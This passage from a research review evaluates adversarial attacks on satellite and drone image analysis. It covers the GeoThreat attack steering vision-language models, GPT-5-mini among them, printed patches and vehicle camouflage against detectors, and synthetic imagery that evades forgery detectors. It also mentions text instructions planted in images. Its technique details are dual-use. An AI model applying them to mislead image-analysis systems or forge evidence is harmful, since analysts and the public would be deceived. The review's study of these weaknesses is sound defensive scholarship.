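The sensor matters much more if the alteration has to be made in the physical scene. Czaja and colleagues point out that an attacker on the ground may be unable to set each band of a pixel independently, because real materials reflect the bands in fixed combinations. Green paint, for example, can look like grass in visible light but not in near-infrared. Someone who edits the image file can set each band separately, although a combination that no real material produces could reveal the change.

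In radar, the echo from one point on the ground is spread over many raw measurements, which software combines to form the image. An attacker who alters the raw data therefore cannot change one pixel at a time. Fu and colleagues cite attacks that account for such constraints, including a radar attack guided by a model of how objects scatter microwaves and a hyperspectral attack limited to physically consistent mixtures of materials. The success of these attacks depends on how well the models describe the sensor and the scene. A high success rate from freely editing a finished radar image does not show that anyone could produce the same effect with objects on the ground.

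### Making a model describe another scene

A vision-language model can describe an image in free text rather than choose from a fixed list of labels. GeoThreat, an attack developed by Fu and colleagues, is designed to make such a model describe a scene the attacker has chosen. The attacker supplies an image to alter and a target image showing that scene.

The attack does not use the victim model. As substitutes, Fu and colleagues took the image encoders of five versions of the public image-and-text model CLIP. Each encoder divides an image into small squares and produces a list of numbers for each square, plus one list, z, for the whole image. If z′ is the list for the altered image and zₜ the list for the target, the attack tries to reduce

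1 − cos(z′, zₜ)

The cosine is 1 when two lists point in the same direction, so the result is zero when the encoder describes both images in the same way. A second term makes a similar comparison for individual squares, concentrating on those that matter most for the resemblance. This helps the attack reproduce details, such as parked cars, as well as the general type of scene. The attack averages over the five encoders, which favours changes that mislead all of them. It takes 300 steps and keeps the changes within a limit of 16/255.

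Fu and colleagues paired 500 images from UCM with 500 from SIRI-WHU, two collections of overhead images, so that each pair showed different types of land cover. They altered the UCM images in one test and the SIRI-WHU images in the other, using the other image in each pair as the target. Each model described the altered image and the target image in one sentence each, and a language model scored the similarity of the two sentences from 0 to 1. The attack success rate is the share of pairs that scored above 0.5.

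| Model | Type | Success, UCM altered | Success, SIRI-WHU altered | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | general, open | 88.0% | 88.0% | 0.73 and 0.76 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | general, open | 78.6% | 83.0% | 0.67 and 0.72 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | general, open | 73.2% | 80.8% | 0.62 and 0.69 |
| GeoChat | remote sensing | 72.0% | 75.0% | 0.63 and 0.64 |
| TEOChat | remote sensing | 70.8% | 72.6% | 0.61 and 0.64 |
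| GPT-5-mini | general, proprietary | 50.0% | 70.6% | 0.50 and 0.61 |

Without an attack, the average similarity was at most 0.17 and no pair passed the threshold. Random disturbance is therefore an unlikely explanation, because it would have to produce a description of one particular other scene. In one example, the models described a residential area as parking lots with cars.

Some of these tests may not be fully black-box, because many vision-language models use a CLIP encoder and a substitute may therefore share components with its target. GPT-5-mini is the most useful case because outsiders cannot inspect its internals. GeoThreat did much better against it than the strongest earlier attack in the comparison, and that earlier attack succeeded on 30% and 39% of the pairs. M-Attack, whose developers had claimed over 90% success against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1, reached only 12% and 20%.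 The models, images and tests all differed, but an attack's reported success rate on everyday photographs does not reliably predict its effect on overhead images.

Using more substitutes usually helped, but not always. An older attack succeeded against GPT-5-mini on up to 11.8% of the UCM images when computed on one of five encoders at a time, but on only 8.8% when computed on all five together.

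The similarity measure makes it somewhat unclear what these rates mean in practice. A description that mentions both the target's parking lot and the original houses could score just above 0.5. An analyst looking for houses would find that answer muddled but not false. On the other hand, a completely wrong description counts as a failed attack if it doesn't resemble the target. The rates therefore do not measure how often a model misses what the image shows. For GPT-5-mini, the average similarity in the harder setting was exactly 0.50, so a slightly stricter threshold might have lowered the success rate considerably. Fu and colleagues do not report results for other thresholds or whether human readers checked the scores.

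They also ran a classification test, in which an attack succeeded if the model picked the target's label from a list. GeoThreat again did best, and the two remote-sensing models were especially vulnerable. In the captioning test, InstructBLIP was the most vulnerable. Training a model on overhead images evidently does not protect it, but the two tests gave conflicting results on whether it makes the model more vulnerable.

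The images were only 224 by 224 pixels. A satellite image of the compound may be thousands of pixels wide, and the software would have to cut it up or shrink it first. Shrinking averages neighbouring pixels and could weaken the perturbation, while cutting could separate parts that the attack relies on. But the attack survived whatever processing GPT-5-mini applied to the small images, which suggests some resilience. Fu and colleagues call the changes imperceptible, but the perturbation budget is large enough that a careful viewer might notice them over smooth areas such as water.

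GPT-5-mini is also not representative of the best models available. It is the smaller version of a 2025 model, and its developer and competitors have since released stronger ones. Gemini-2.5-Flash was on the list of models to test, but the captioning results do not include it, so they cover only one proprietary model. A stronger model may describe unaltered images better without being harder to mislead, since in change detection the models that did better on unaltered images were not reliably harder to mislead. The rates for GPT-5-mini are therefore not a reliable estimate for current systems, which could be easier or harder to mislead.

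Vision-language models can also read text in an image. In principle, an attacker could add a false caption or an instruction addressed to the model, without needing gradients or a substitute model. GeoThreat does not test this, and a defence against computed perturbations would not necessarily stop it, because the added text can be clearly legible.

### Comparing the rates

The table shows what each attacker had to work with and what counted as success. Where a study tried several versions of an attack, the table gives the result for the strongest version or the one described above.

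| Study | Software | What the attacker had | Size of change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czaja and colleagues | scene classifier | full access | opaque square, 30–50 m wide | chosen label on 12–53% of images |
| Wang and colleagues | scene classifiers | full access to the target, or to another network | 10 levels, then rescaled | any wrong label on 95–97%, or 72–93% |
| Xu and Ghamisi | scene classifiers | another network, trained on the same images | level "1", five steps, unit not stated | any wrong label on 59–94% |
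| Dai et al. | object detectors | full access | 6 units, ten steps | mAP reduced to 0.8–6.6% |
| Bai and colleagues | scene classifiers | the downloaded base network, or a different one | 16/255 | accuracy down 62–84 points, or 21–71 |
| Fu and colleagues | vision-language models | five CLIP encoders | 16/255, 300 steps | description close to the target's on 50–88% |

Simply ranking the 97% from Wang and colleagues above the 50% against GPT-5-mini would be misleading. Wang and colleagues had the network's parameters and only needed it to give some wrong label. The attackers of GPT-5-mini could not inspect the model and had to make it describe a chosen scene, though they had a larger budget. The 50% is more relevant to an analyst who uses a commercial model, and arguably more worrying.

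## Do attacks work when made on the ground and seen from above?

The evidence is mixed. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021), Du, Chen and colleagues placed printed patterns on and around cars, which lowered a detector's confidence, often sharply, in images taken from a tall building and a drone. In *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022), Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues tested printed patches in a desert and found no video frame in which they worked. Neither group tested satellite images, in which a vehicle fills far fewer pixels.

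### From the printer to the pixel

If whoever runs the compound prints a pattern to hide a truck parked there, the first obstacle is that the printer may not reproduce the colours accurately. In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) printed a chart of 216 colours, scanned it and compared the scanned colours with the ones they had requested. The printed colours were 46% less vivid on average, and the typical error was large enough for anyone to notice.

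Outdoors, sunlight can put glare on the pattern and a tree can shade half of it. Haze scatters extra light into the camera, which brightens the dark areas and reduces contrast. Viewing the pattern at an angle also makes it look shorter. From 70 degrees off vertical, a flat pattern 2 metres long looks as short as a 0.68-metre one seen from directly above.

Limited resolution is probably the attacker's biggest obstacle. In a satellite image with 0.3 metres per pixel, a square pattern 2 metres wide on a roof is 2/0.3 = 6.7 pixels wide and covers about 44 pixels. Its edges rarely line up with pixel edges, so some of those pixels also include the surrounding roof.

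Each pixel records roughly the average brightness of the area it covers. Suppose the pattern is a chessboard of black and white squares, each 10 centimetres wide. A 30-centimetre pixel that lines up with the squares covers nine of them, and four or five of those are white. If black is 0 and white is 255, the pixel's value is either 113 or 142, so the contrast falls from 255 levels to less than 30. Squares of 30 centimetres could keep their full contrast if they lined up with the pixels, but only six or seven of them fit across the pattern.

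Shrestha and colleagues calculate how many points of a design fall within the width of one image pixel:

ρ = R · g / s

Here R is the number of points along one side of the design, g is the width of ground that one pixel covers, and s is the printed width. Their design had 256 points per side and was printed 2 metres wide, and they optimised it for pixels covering 5.6 centimetres. This gives a ρ of about 7, so they blurred the design during optimisation to remove detail the camera could not record. At 0.3 metres per pixel, ρ would be about 38.

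The patch that Du and colleagues put on car roofs would cover about 11 pixels at that resolution. The strips they laid on the ground around cars would be less than one pixel wide.

### Optimising over random conditions

A pattern computed for one exact picture will often fail when the camera moves or the light changes. To avoid this, researchers use a method called expectation over transformation (EOT), which looks for a pattern that works on average under randomly varied conditions. In simplified form:

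P* = arg min over P of E[ S(x, t(P)) ]

P is the pattern, x is an image drawn at random from a collection, and t is a random transformation, such as turning the pattern by 12 degrees and darkening it slightly. S is the detector's confidence that the image contains the object after the program has pasted in the transformed pattern. E is the average over many draws of x and t. At each step, the program draws x and t again and adjusts P to lower S.

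Suppose a detector reports a truck if its confidence is at least 0.5, and the designer tests two patterns at five slightly different sizes. Pattern A lowers the confidence to 0.1 at one size but leaves it at 0.9 at the other four, for an average of 0.74. Pattern B lowers it to 0.4 at every size. A designer who tested only the size where A works would choose A. A designer using expectation over transformation (EOT) would compare the averages and choose B, which hides the truck at all five sizes.

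Du and colleagues varied the pattern's size, rotated it by up to 20 degrees, and changed its brightness and contrast. They also penalised both colours a printer cannot reproduce and abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels.

The method prepares a pattern only for the conditions it randomly samples, and it cannot restore detail that the camera does not record. Adding more conditions can also weaken the pattern. When Du and colleagues added simulated rain, snow and fog, their roof patch reduced confidence by 60% in digital tests on street images, compared with 71% for a patch optimised without weather. The patch optimised with weather did worse even on images with simulated weather.

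Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, repeated the digital comparison and got mixed results. Patches optimised with simulated weather reduced the detector's confidence less than those optimised without it in all six comparisons, but they also left it with lower detection accuracy (mAP) in all six. Woo and Lee concluded that simulated weather doesn't help, but that depends on whether the attacker cares about confidence scores or detection errors.

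### Two field experiments

| | Du and colleagues | Hartnett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Site | a street and a car park | a desert property in California |
| Camera height | 40 m (building) and 60 m (drone) | mostly about 120 m (drone) |
| Detector | YOLOv3, retrained on overhead images of cars | four versions of Faster R-CNN |
| Main patches | 1.19 × 0.84 m on the roof, or three strips of 3.2 × 0.2 m around the car | 1.22 × 1.22 m |
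| Images used to design them | the same street and car park | collections from other places |
| Intended effect | lower confidence that a car is present | false detections on the patch and missed objects nearby |
| Result | average confidence 25–80% lower | no frame with the intended effect |

Both groups had full access to the detectors when they designed the patches. Du and colleagues filmed three cars with and without the printed patterns and compared the detector's average confidence in each car. In the street, the roof patches left 20 to 34% of the original confidence. In the car park, they left 21% for one car, 51% for another and 75% for the third. The strips around the car left 43% in one test and 75% in the other, although they had done better than the roof patches in the digital tests. (The text of the study gives the largest reduction as 85%, but the lowest figure in its results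 corresponds to 80%.)

Whether a car disappears from the output depends on its starting confidence. A car that starts at 0.9 and keeps a quarter of its confidence falls to about 0.23, well below the 0.5 threshold the researchers used to find cars in the original images. If it keeps three quarters, it stays at about 0.68 and the detector still reports it. The attack was therefore strong enough to hide some cars but would probably have left others visible.

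The field test also had no control with a random printed pattern. In the digital tests, random patterns on the roof reduced confidence by 29% in the street and 51% in the car park, compared with 71% and 88% for computed patterns. In the car park field test, confidence for one car fell by only 25%, less than with random patterns in the digital test. The street results are more convincing because confidence fell by 66 to 80%, far more than with random patterns in the digital test. But without a printed control, the field test cannot separate the effect of the computed design from that of covering the roof with something unfamiliar.

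Hartnett and colleagues, from the research organisation RAND and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), filmed 22 video sequences of a Jeep driving around a property. They fixed patches to the Jeep and laid others on the ground along its route. In the three example frames, the detector made no false detections at the patch on the Jeep's roof and still marked the Jeep, labelling it a haul truck, a truck and, in a closer view, a building.

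They checked whether they had made a mistake. The digital patches had reduced one detector's mAP from 0.45 to zero, while a random patch of the same size reduced it to 0.27. Pasting a patch digitally into a desert image also worked. Close-up phone photographs of the printed patches produced many false detections, so printing alone had not destroyed the effect. But in a phone photograph of the Jeep with several patches attached, the detector produced no detections on the patches.

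### Why the results differ

The most likely reason is size. Hartnett and colleagues designed one of their patches to be 160 pixels wide in satellite images with 0.3 metres per pixel, which corresponds to 48 metres on the ground. The printed patch measured 1.22 metres, about one-fortieth of that. In a digital example, shrinking either the patch or the image to 89.5% of its size removed the effect. They used random resizing for only one patch, and only between half and double its size. Du and colleagues matched the digital pattern to its real size in the scene from the start.

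The two groups also looked for different things. Du and colleagues would have recorded a drop in confidence from 0.9 to 0.6 as a one-third reduction. Hartnett and colleagues inspected the frames for false or missing boxes, so they would probably have counted the same drop as no effect, and their physical test does not rule out such partial effects.

Du and colleagues also designed their patches using images of the places where they later used them, taken from the same heights. This is a large advantage, but the compound's owner could realistically have it too, because they can fly a drone over the compound as often as they like. An owner who expects to be observed by satellite would have to buy satellite images instead.

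The desert detectors were weak, which makes the failure harder to interpret. The one retrained on satellite images had an mAP of 0.05 on its own test images, compared with about 0.22 for the baseline published by the organisers of the image collection. Hartnett and colleagues argue that many real users will also run lightly retrained models in unfamiliar conditions. That is plausible, but it is hard to measure the effect of an attack on a detector that already mislabels a Jeep as a haul truck.

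The two experiments are compatible. An attacker with the detector's parameters and pictures of the site can weaken detection from 40 to 60 metres away, but patches designed for other places and a very different scale can fail completely. Both groups draw broader conclusions than this. Du and colleagues describe a threat to satellite image processing but did not test it. Hartnett and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples pose no serious threat to overhead detection with current methods, although they left out most of the technique designed to make patches work outdoors.

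### Finding the camouflage

Even if a patch hides a truck from one model, another model might find the patch. Van Etten (2022) tested this in *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery*, working at a laboratory of In-Q-Tel, a non-profit firm that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies. He pasted ten patches from earlier studies into satellite images and trained a detector to find them. The detector's F-score was 0.999, where 1 is perfect.

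He then designed 24 new patches, many of them partly transparent, and pasted them over cars, vans, trucks and buses in drone images. They reduced the vehicle detector's average F-score from 0.55 to 0.38. A second detector, trained on ten of the patches, found the 24 patches with an average score of 0.68, so they were about 24% easier to find than vehicles without patches. Larger and more opaque patches hid vehicles better but were easier to spot.

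Two grey patches were the exception. They reduced vehicle detection to 0.25 and 0.38, and the patch detector scored only 0.13 and 0.12 on them. Van Etten's suggestion that the detector missed them because they were grey and its training patches were coloured is doubtful. The names of two training patches also mark them as grey, and the detector did much better on four other grey patches that it had not seen in training. The result still shows that a detector trained on known patches can miss a new one.

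An attacker could also design a patch to mislead both detectors at once, which Van Etten did not test. All of his patches were digital, so printing and haze did not degrade them. At satellite resolution, a patch blurred into a dozen pixels may be much harder to find, but it may also hide the vehicle less effectively.

### Changing the whole vehicle

An attack can occupy more pixels if it covers the whole vehicle. In *Texture- and Shape-Based Adversarial Attacks for Overhead Image Vehicle Detection*, Yeghiazaryan, Namburu and colleagues (2024) did this with computer models of cars in images with 12.5 centimetres per pixel. They consider the patches of Du and colleagues too small to work at that resolution.

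They tested how much of the effect remained under practical limits, when the pattern had to consist of blocks about 15 centimetres wide, leave the windows clear, or use only five colours. Their success rate is the number of vehicles that the detector newly missed minus the number it newly found, divided by the number it had found originally. The table gives the average for three detectors whose parameters were available to the attack. The first column of results uses the rendering program they used to design the patterns, and the second uses a more realistic one.

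| Change to the vehicle | Design renderer | Realistic renderer |
|---|---|---|
| Any pattern, whole surface | 96% | 70% |
| 15 cm blocks | 95% | 64% |
| Windows left clear | 76% | 44% |
| Blocks, clear windows, five colours chosen by the program | 68% | 42% |
| Blocks, clear windows, five colours taken from the background | 13% | 45% |
| Random blocks in five background colours | 3% | 20% |
| Changed shape only | 90% | 79% |
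| Changed shape, with blocks in five background colours | 89% | 78% |

Using 15-centimetre blocks weakened the attack only slightly, as expected when each pixel covers 12.5 centimetres and can hardly record finer detail. Leaving the windows clear weakened it far more.

Yeghiazaryan and colleagues conclude that more practical camouflage is less effective. This is broadly true, but the ranking changes with the renderer. The five background colours appeared almost useless in the design renderer, but in the realistic renderer they did as well as the other patterns that left the windows clear. Random blocks also hid a fifth of the vehicles in the realistic renderer, so the computed arrangement accounts for only about half of the 45%.

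For the shape-only result, added parts could stick out by up to 40% of the car's width, or about 70 centimetres on a car 1.8 metres wide. A vehicle altered that much may no longer look like an ordinary car to a person either. All the results come from rendered images, and nobody built the altered vehicles.

Covering an object's whole surface with a pattern may work well against an overhead camera. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) compares several vehicle patterns in simulation, with full access to a YOLOv3 detector. The paper reports that the detector found 65% of cars with one earlier pattern when the camera was level with them, but none when it looked down at 45 or 60 degrees. Unpatterned wheels help the detector find a car, and they are harder to see from above. But the detector found only 45% of ordinary cars at 60 degrees, so it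 already performed poorly at steep angles.

### The newest physical tests

Most earlier tests did not separate the effect of a computed pattern from the effect of sticking any large object on a vehicle. Shrestha and colleagues compared each of their decals with an ordinary design of the same size. They used only colours they had measured from their printer and made sure each decal would fit on a single flat panel. In simulations covering 2,534 views of three vehicles, they measured the share of vehicles that each model detected in the original image but missed with the decal.

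The results depended heavily on the model. DeepLabv3, which labels every pixel, missed 77% of the vehicles with the computed decal and 17% with the ordinary one. A small version of SegFormer, which also labels every pixel, missed only 13% with the computed decal and 0.1% with the ordinary one, although the attacker had its parameters. The four object detectors missed at most 2.6 percentage points more vehicles with a computed decal than with an ordinary one, and giving the attacker full access to one of them made no visible difference.

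Compared with decals that could use any colour in an evenly spaced digital set, those restricted to colours measured from the printer did clearly better against three of the six models trained to label a fixed set of classes. They did worse against two of the four detectors and against a model that takes a text description of what to find. Printing therefore does not always weaken an attack, provided that the designer measures the printer's colours beforehand.

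The researchers then printed decals, put them on die-cast model vehicles and photographed them at close range. A model at one fiftieth of full size, seen from one fiftieth of the distance, fills as many pixels as the real vehicle would. None of the attacks succeeded. From this they calculate that the true success rate is probably no higher than 13.3%, which is still consistent with the 12.1% they had found in simulation.

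At the usual 95% confidence level, that limit corresponds to 21 attempts without a success. If the decal worked 12.1% of the time, 21 independent attempts would all fail about 7% of the time. The test therefore makes a high success rate unlikely for this decal, but cannot distinguish a modest effect from none. Scale models also leave out the haze between a real vehicle and a distant camera.

Woo and Lee's table of physical results credits earlier work and gives the same scores and numbers of video frames as Du and colleagues' paper, so it is not independent evidence from a second field test. Woo and Lee's new evidence is digital. Shrestha and colleagues cite the paper as separate support for a large gap between digital and physical results, which in effect counts Du and colleagues' experiment twice.

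*VFACamou* (2026) presents a method for designing camouflage clothing meant to hide people from drones as the drone's distance and angle change. It reports significantly lower detection rates for several detectors. Clothing covers even fewer pixels than a car roof, so success at drone height would be little evidence that it would work against satellites.

The recent tests have better controls, and they make the 2021 results look less typical because a computed decal can have almost no more effect on a detector than an ordinary one. They do not overturn those results, because the patterns, models and measures of success all differed. The physical attack on building change detection described earlier faces the same losses, although a roof offers much more space than a car.

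### Tyres and decoys in war

Satellite images from 2023 show car tyres laid across the wings and bodies of Russian bombers parked at an air base. Their purpose is uncertain. One suggestion was that they protect the aircraft from small drones. In 2024, an official of US Central Command linked the tyres to image-matching seekers, which guide a missile by comparing the view from its camera with a stored picture of the target.

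The explanation is technically plausible because tyres could lower a template's correlation score. They do not rely on fine detail that a camera might miss, and people can lay them out without knowing the seeker's software. There is no public sign that anyone computed their arrangement, so they are closer to traditional camouflage than to an adversarial patch.

The official's statement is evidence that people with access to military information took the idea seriously, but it is not a test result. There is no public record of a missile missing, or a recognition program failing, because of the tyres. The survival of a tyre-covered aircraft is weak evidence that the tyres work, because the aircraft may never have been a target.

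Armies also use painted outlines of aircraft and inflatable models of vehicles to mislead an enemy. Photographs and satellite images show that these decoys exist, but not whether they fool software or a person looking at a screen. If a missile hits an inflatable launcher, either a person or the software may have chosen the wrong target. To attribute the mistake to the software, an investigator would need to know what it reported and whether a person had already picked the target.

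A decoy can also succeed without any fault in the recognition model, because a good inflatable tank looks like a tank. An aircraft painted on the ground should be easier to expose than an inflatable one, since it has no height and casts no shadow.

These methods support Hartnett and colleagues' point that an attacker has little reason to use a computed patch if a cheap sheet or a decoy works as well. None of the field experiments compared patches with sheets or decoys, though that would be more useful to an analyst than another test comparing a patch only with a bare vehicle.

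### What SABER is meant to test

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) has a programme called Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER). It is meant to set up a team that attacks AI-based military systems under realistic conditions to find out how they fail. The attacks are to include physical changes to the scene as well as computed perturbations, cyberattacks and electronic interference.

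Testing whole systems would address a gap in the published research, which mostly tests one model at a time. A deployed system may combine several sensors, track an object over many frames and ask a person to confirm the result. A patch that fools the detector in a few frames might have no effect on such a system. Testing the detector alone would also miss any weakness in the connections between the system's parts.

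DARPA has described SABER's aims publicly, but no test results are publicly known. The programme shows that DARPA considers the risk worth investigating, but it provides no evidence yet of how often attacks succeed in the field. Some findings may stay secret because details of a weakness in a military system would help an attacker.

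## Can synthetic images pass as real evidence?

People have repeatedly accepted synthetic images as real, sometimes with practical consequences. There is little public evidence that these images have misled automated analysis software, but that software generally has no way to reject them. Specialised detectors catch nearly all synthetic images from generators whose images were in their training data. They do considerably worse on images from new generators, and an attacker can alter a synthetic image to evade them.

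A synthetic image causes a different kind of error from a perturbation. If a perturbation makes a classifier label a warehouse as farmland, an analyst who opens the file can see the warehouse and correct the label. If someone generates a picture of a warehouse that doesn't exist, the classifier labels it "warehouse" and the analyst sees a warehouse too. The label is correct for the picture, but it's a mistake to treat the picture as a record of a real place. Training a model to resist perturbations doesn't prevent this mistake, and a more capable model may just describe the false scene in more detail.

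### Building on a real image

A forger can add a bomb crater to a real satellite image of a compound by having a generative model fill in one small area, which is called inpainting. Arndt, Varshney and colleagues (2026) made such partly synthetic images at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, as they describe in *Towards a satellite image manipulation and deepfake localization benchmark dataset*. They gave each inserted object, such as an aircraft, the right size in metres, and pasted only the generated area back into the original. The rest of the image stayed the same, and the file kept its map coordinates.

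An image of a compound with a false crater edited into the yard should align with archive images almost as well as the original would. Suppose the image measures 1,000 by 1,000 pixels and the crater covers 200 by 200 of them, or 4%. If the matching software would normally find 300 correct pairs of points, spread evenly, the edit removes about 12, and the other 288 still fit one transformation. Change detection then compares the crater with the intact yard in last month's image and correctly reports that the two images differ, although the compound has no crater. The same technique could cover a new building with generated bare ground, so that the software would find no difference.

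Published tests of change detection on such pairs are hard to find, so this is inferred from how the software works. A forgery could fail in several ways. Some inpainting programs regenerate the entire image, which might alter every roof slightly and produce false changes across the map. The shadow of an inserted building has to match the other shadows. A screenshot has usually lost its coordinates, so the analyst's software would have to find the position from the picture alone. The forger must also start with a base image of the right place.

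### The Tehran Times image

The forger did not meet that last condition in the best-known case of 2026. During the war between Iran and the United States and Israel, the Tehran Times, a state-aligned newspaper, posted a before-and-after comparison on X that it claimed showed a destroyed US radar at a base in Qatar. According to researchers cited in The Straits Times' *Fake AI satellite imagery spurs US-Iran war disinformation*, the picture was an AI-altered version of a 2025 Google Earth image of a base in Bahrain. A row of cars stood in identical positions in both images.

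The picture received millions of views in several languages. View counts do not measure how many people believed it, and the report mentions no automated system that accepted it as real. Image matching might even have helped to expose it, because it should have found few points consistent with archive images of the base in Qatar and a great many consistent with images of the base in Bahrain. A forger who started from an image of the right base would have avoided this mismatch.

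Brady Africk, a researcher who analyses satellite images, told the news agency AFP that many fakes have odd angles, blurred details and features that do not exist on the ground. He thought others were edited by hand. Another fake from the same war had nonsensical coordinates. These flaws are useful clues, but this sample includes only fakes that were exposed, so it probably makes forgers look less competent than they are.

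A synthetic picture that appeared to have been taken at ground level had a clearer practical effect. After an earthquake in north-west England in 2025, the rail infrastructure operator Network Rail halted trains when it received a picture of a collapsed bridge. The disruption affected 32 services before anyone established that the picture was AI-generated, according to anlen and Wojciak (2026), in *AI Detection Was Built for Faces. Climate Deception Targets Environments*. Their account does not indicate that image analysis software played a part in the decision.

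### Google Earth's image generator

On 30 July 2026, Google added its image generator Nano Banana 2 to Google Earth. A user could zoom in on any place, type a description and receive an altered picture based on Google's satellite, aerial or 3D images. Google suggested uses such as property plans and a reconstruction of Pompeii. Within hours, the investigator Henk van Ess had made images that showed refugees near the Mexican border and a nuclear plant in Iran. A reporter for 404 Media produced an image of a blast crater in Los Angeles, as Engadget's *Google rolls back the needless AI generation tools* (2026) describes.

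Google withdrew the feature the next day. It said that people trust Google Earth for a reliable view of the world and that users had shared screenshots that appeared to violate its policies. It promised to strengthen the safeguards before restoring the feature. In its defence, Google pointed out that other Google Earth users could not see the generated images and that each image carried an invisible watermark, SynthID. Critics disputed the watermark's usefulness.

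Matt Korda, who had created a false Russian missile silo next to a real one, criticized Google's tool in the Federation of American Scientists' *Google Introduces Deepfake Satellite Imagery* (2026). He wrote that making a false missile base took no longer than making a property plan, and that a "refine" button could make it more convincing. Google claimed to block harmful topics, but researchers had easily generated images of disasters and bomb craters. Google also relied on viewers to check suspicious pictures, which casual viewers are unlikely to do.

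Korda worries mainly that these pictures could cause panic and cast doubt on genuine evidence, and does not expect them to start wars or influence military targeting on their own. A government accused of bombing a school, for example, could respond with a generated image that shows tunnels beneath it. This use of false images may be the most serious objection for analysts, because the false image only has to make the genuine one look disputed.

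Most of the published examples were demonstrations by people who openly said the images were fake. But ETV Bharat's *Google Rolls Back AI Feature That Generated Fake Satellite Images In Seconds* (2026) reports a warning from GeoConfirmed, a volunteer group that verifies images of conflicts, that people were already creating false military positions and relabelling buildings as schools. None of these accounts identifies anyone who acted on such a picture. PetaPixel's *Google Earth Pulls AI Image Generator After Users Created Misleading Images* (2026) describes BBC tests in which Google's assistant Gemini could be tricked into calling some of the fakes real. Gemini was checking where the pictures came from, so the tests don't show whether such fakes can fool change detection or object recognition.

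The withdrawal removed a convenient tool, but The Decoder's *Google handed users the easiest possible tool for fake satellite imagery* points out that anyone can still make such pictures by editing a Google Earth screenshot with another image generator or Photoshop.

### Detectors and the generators they know

Research on the problem is older than these cases. In 2021, Bo Zhao and colleagues introduced the idea of "deep fake geography" with satellite images of cities that looked realistic but were geographically false. They used a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator learns by competing with a second network that tries to recognise its output. The generator learned the appearance of one city and applied it to the base map of another, according to *Evaluation of Pre-Trained CNN Models for Geographic Fake Image Detection* (2022). Zhao and colleagues also built a detector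 from hand-designed measures of texture, spatial structure and frequency. It judged each image as a whole, and anlen and Wojciak consider it unsuited to detecting small edits in an otherwise authentic image.

These early images soon became easy to detect. *Deepfake Geography* (2025) reports 95% accuracy on a mixture of Zhao and colleagues' images and a larger collection of GAN images. But most newer generators are diffusion models, which gradually turn random noise into an image and leave different traces from GANs.

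Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RSFAKE-1M*, collected 500,000 satellite images generated by ten diffusion models and 500,000 real ones. Eight existing detectors, not trained on this collection, classified only 50 to 61% of the images correctly, when guessing would give 50%. One of them, which had scored 100% on the 2021 images, scored 53% on these.

Tan and colleagues then trained a separate detector on each generator's images. The one trained on images from GeoSynth, a text-guided model, recognised almost all images from GeoSynth and a close variant, but its accuracy on the other eight generators was only 50 to 54%. Training on inpainted images gave an average accuracy of 91% across all ten generators, but only 57% on one of them.

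All the real images in RSFAKE-1M come from one collection, so a detector can do well by learning what that collection looks like. In *GDD*, Arndt, Dias and colleagues (2026) designed a test to expose this. They trained five detectors on images from five generators and on real images from three collections. They then tested the detectors on images from three new generators, first with more real images from the same collections and then with real images from three other collections. In the table, a false alarm is a real image that the detector marked as synthetic.

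| Detector | Accuracy, known generators | Synthetic images caught, new generators | False alarms, known collections | False alarms, new collections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 99% | 79% | 2% | 18% |
| DINOv3-sup | 99% | 72% | 3% | 7% |
| Co-SPY | 95% | 83% | 11% | 46% |
| SimLBR | 94% | 78% | 8% | 21% |
| UnivFD | 65% | 72% | 45% | 32% |

Detection rates varied widely between generators, which the averages don't show. The detectors caught at least 90% of the images from Stable Diffusion 3.5, a general-purpose model. Some of those images had giveaways such as unnatural symmetry. The detectors caught only 30 to 58% of the images from RSPaint, which edits existing satellite images. The RSPaint result is more worrying for an analyst, because editing a real image is the obvious way to fake a change at a known site.

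Real images from the OrbitalNet collection caused the most false alarms, between 40 and 272 out of 333. They came from the same four satellites as two of the training collections, so an unfamiliar sensor cannot fully explain the errors. The most difficult images included cloudy or low-contrast scenes and landscapes without trees or buildings. An analyst watching a remote compound may have many such images. Increasing the contrast reduced false alarms for AIDE and SimLBR but slightly increased them for DINOv3-sup, the most reliable of the five on real images.

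Co-SPY detected more RSPaint images than any other detector, but it flagged only 58% of them, compared with 82% of the real OrbitalNet images. It would therefore be worse than random guessing at telling those two groups apart.

Arndt and colleagues tested TruFor, software that marks the altered area of a partly synthetic image pixel by pixel, and scored its maps from 0 to 1. The published version scored 0.62 on their edited images, and training on similar edits raised this to 0.80. A version trained on an earlier collection scored 0.95 on that collection but 0.27 on theirs. Their edits included only one generative inpainting model, and they did not test TruFor on an unfamiliar one, so 0.80 is probably optimistic for a forgery made with another program.

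Google Earth's generator belongs to a newer group whose images are also harder to identify with existing detectors. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) report in *A Benchmark Dataset for MLLM-Generated Image Detection* that detectors perform worse on images from Nano Banana 2 and GPT Image 2 than on older test images.

### Compression, resizing and scenes without faces

Investigators rarely receive the original file the generator produced. Social networks shrink and recompress pictures, and people repost screenshots. Shrinking and JPEG compression both discard fine detail, where many generators leave their traces.

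Tan and colleagues shrank their satellite images to 128 by 128 pixels, compressed them at JPEG quality 65 or blurred them. Detectors trained on more of the collection consistently performed better under all three changes. *SciFigDetect* (2026), which tested detectors on generated scientific figures, gives an idea of how large the losses can be. One detector's accuracy fell from 94% to 76% at quality 30, which is heavy compression. Another's fell from 72% to 56% at quality 95, where a person would hardly notice any difference.

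Some detectors hold up better under compression. *Effective Synthetic Image Detection via Noise Residual Clustering* (2026) reports that detection fell from 97% to 92% at quality 30 on images from an older GAN. *DailyBench* (2026) reports that its own detector scored 74 to 85% at quality 50 on three recent generators. Even so, accuracy on clean files is a poor guide to performance on pictures from social media.

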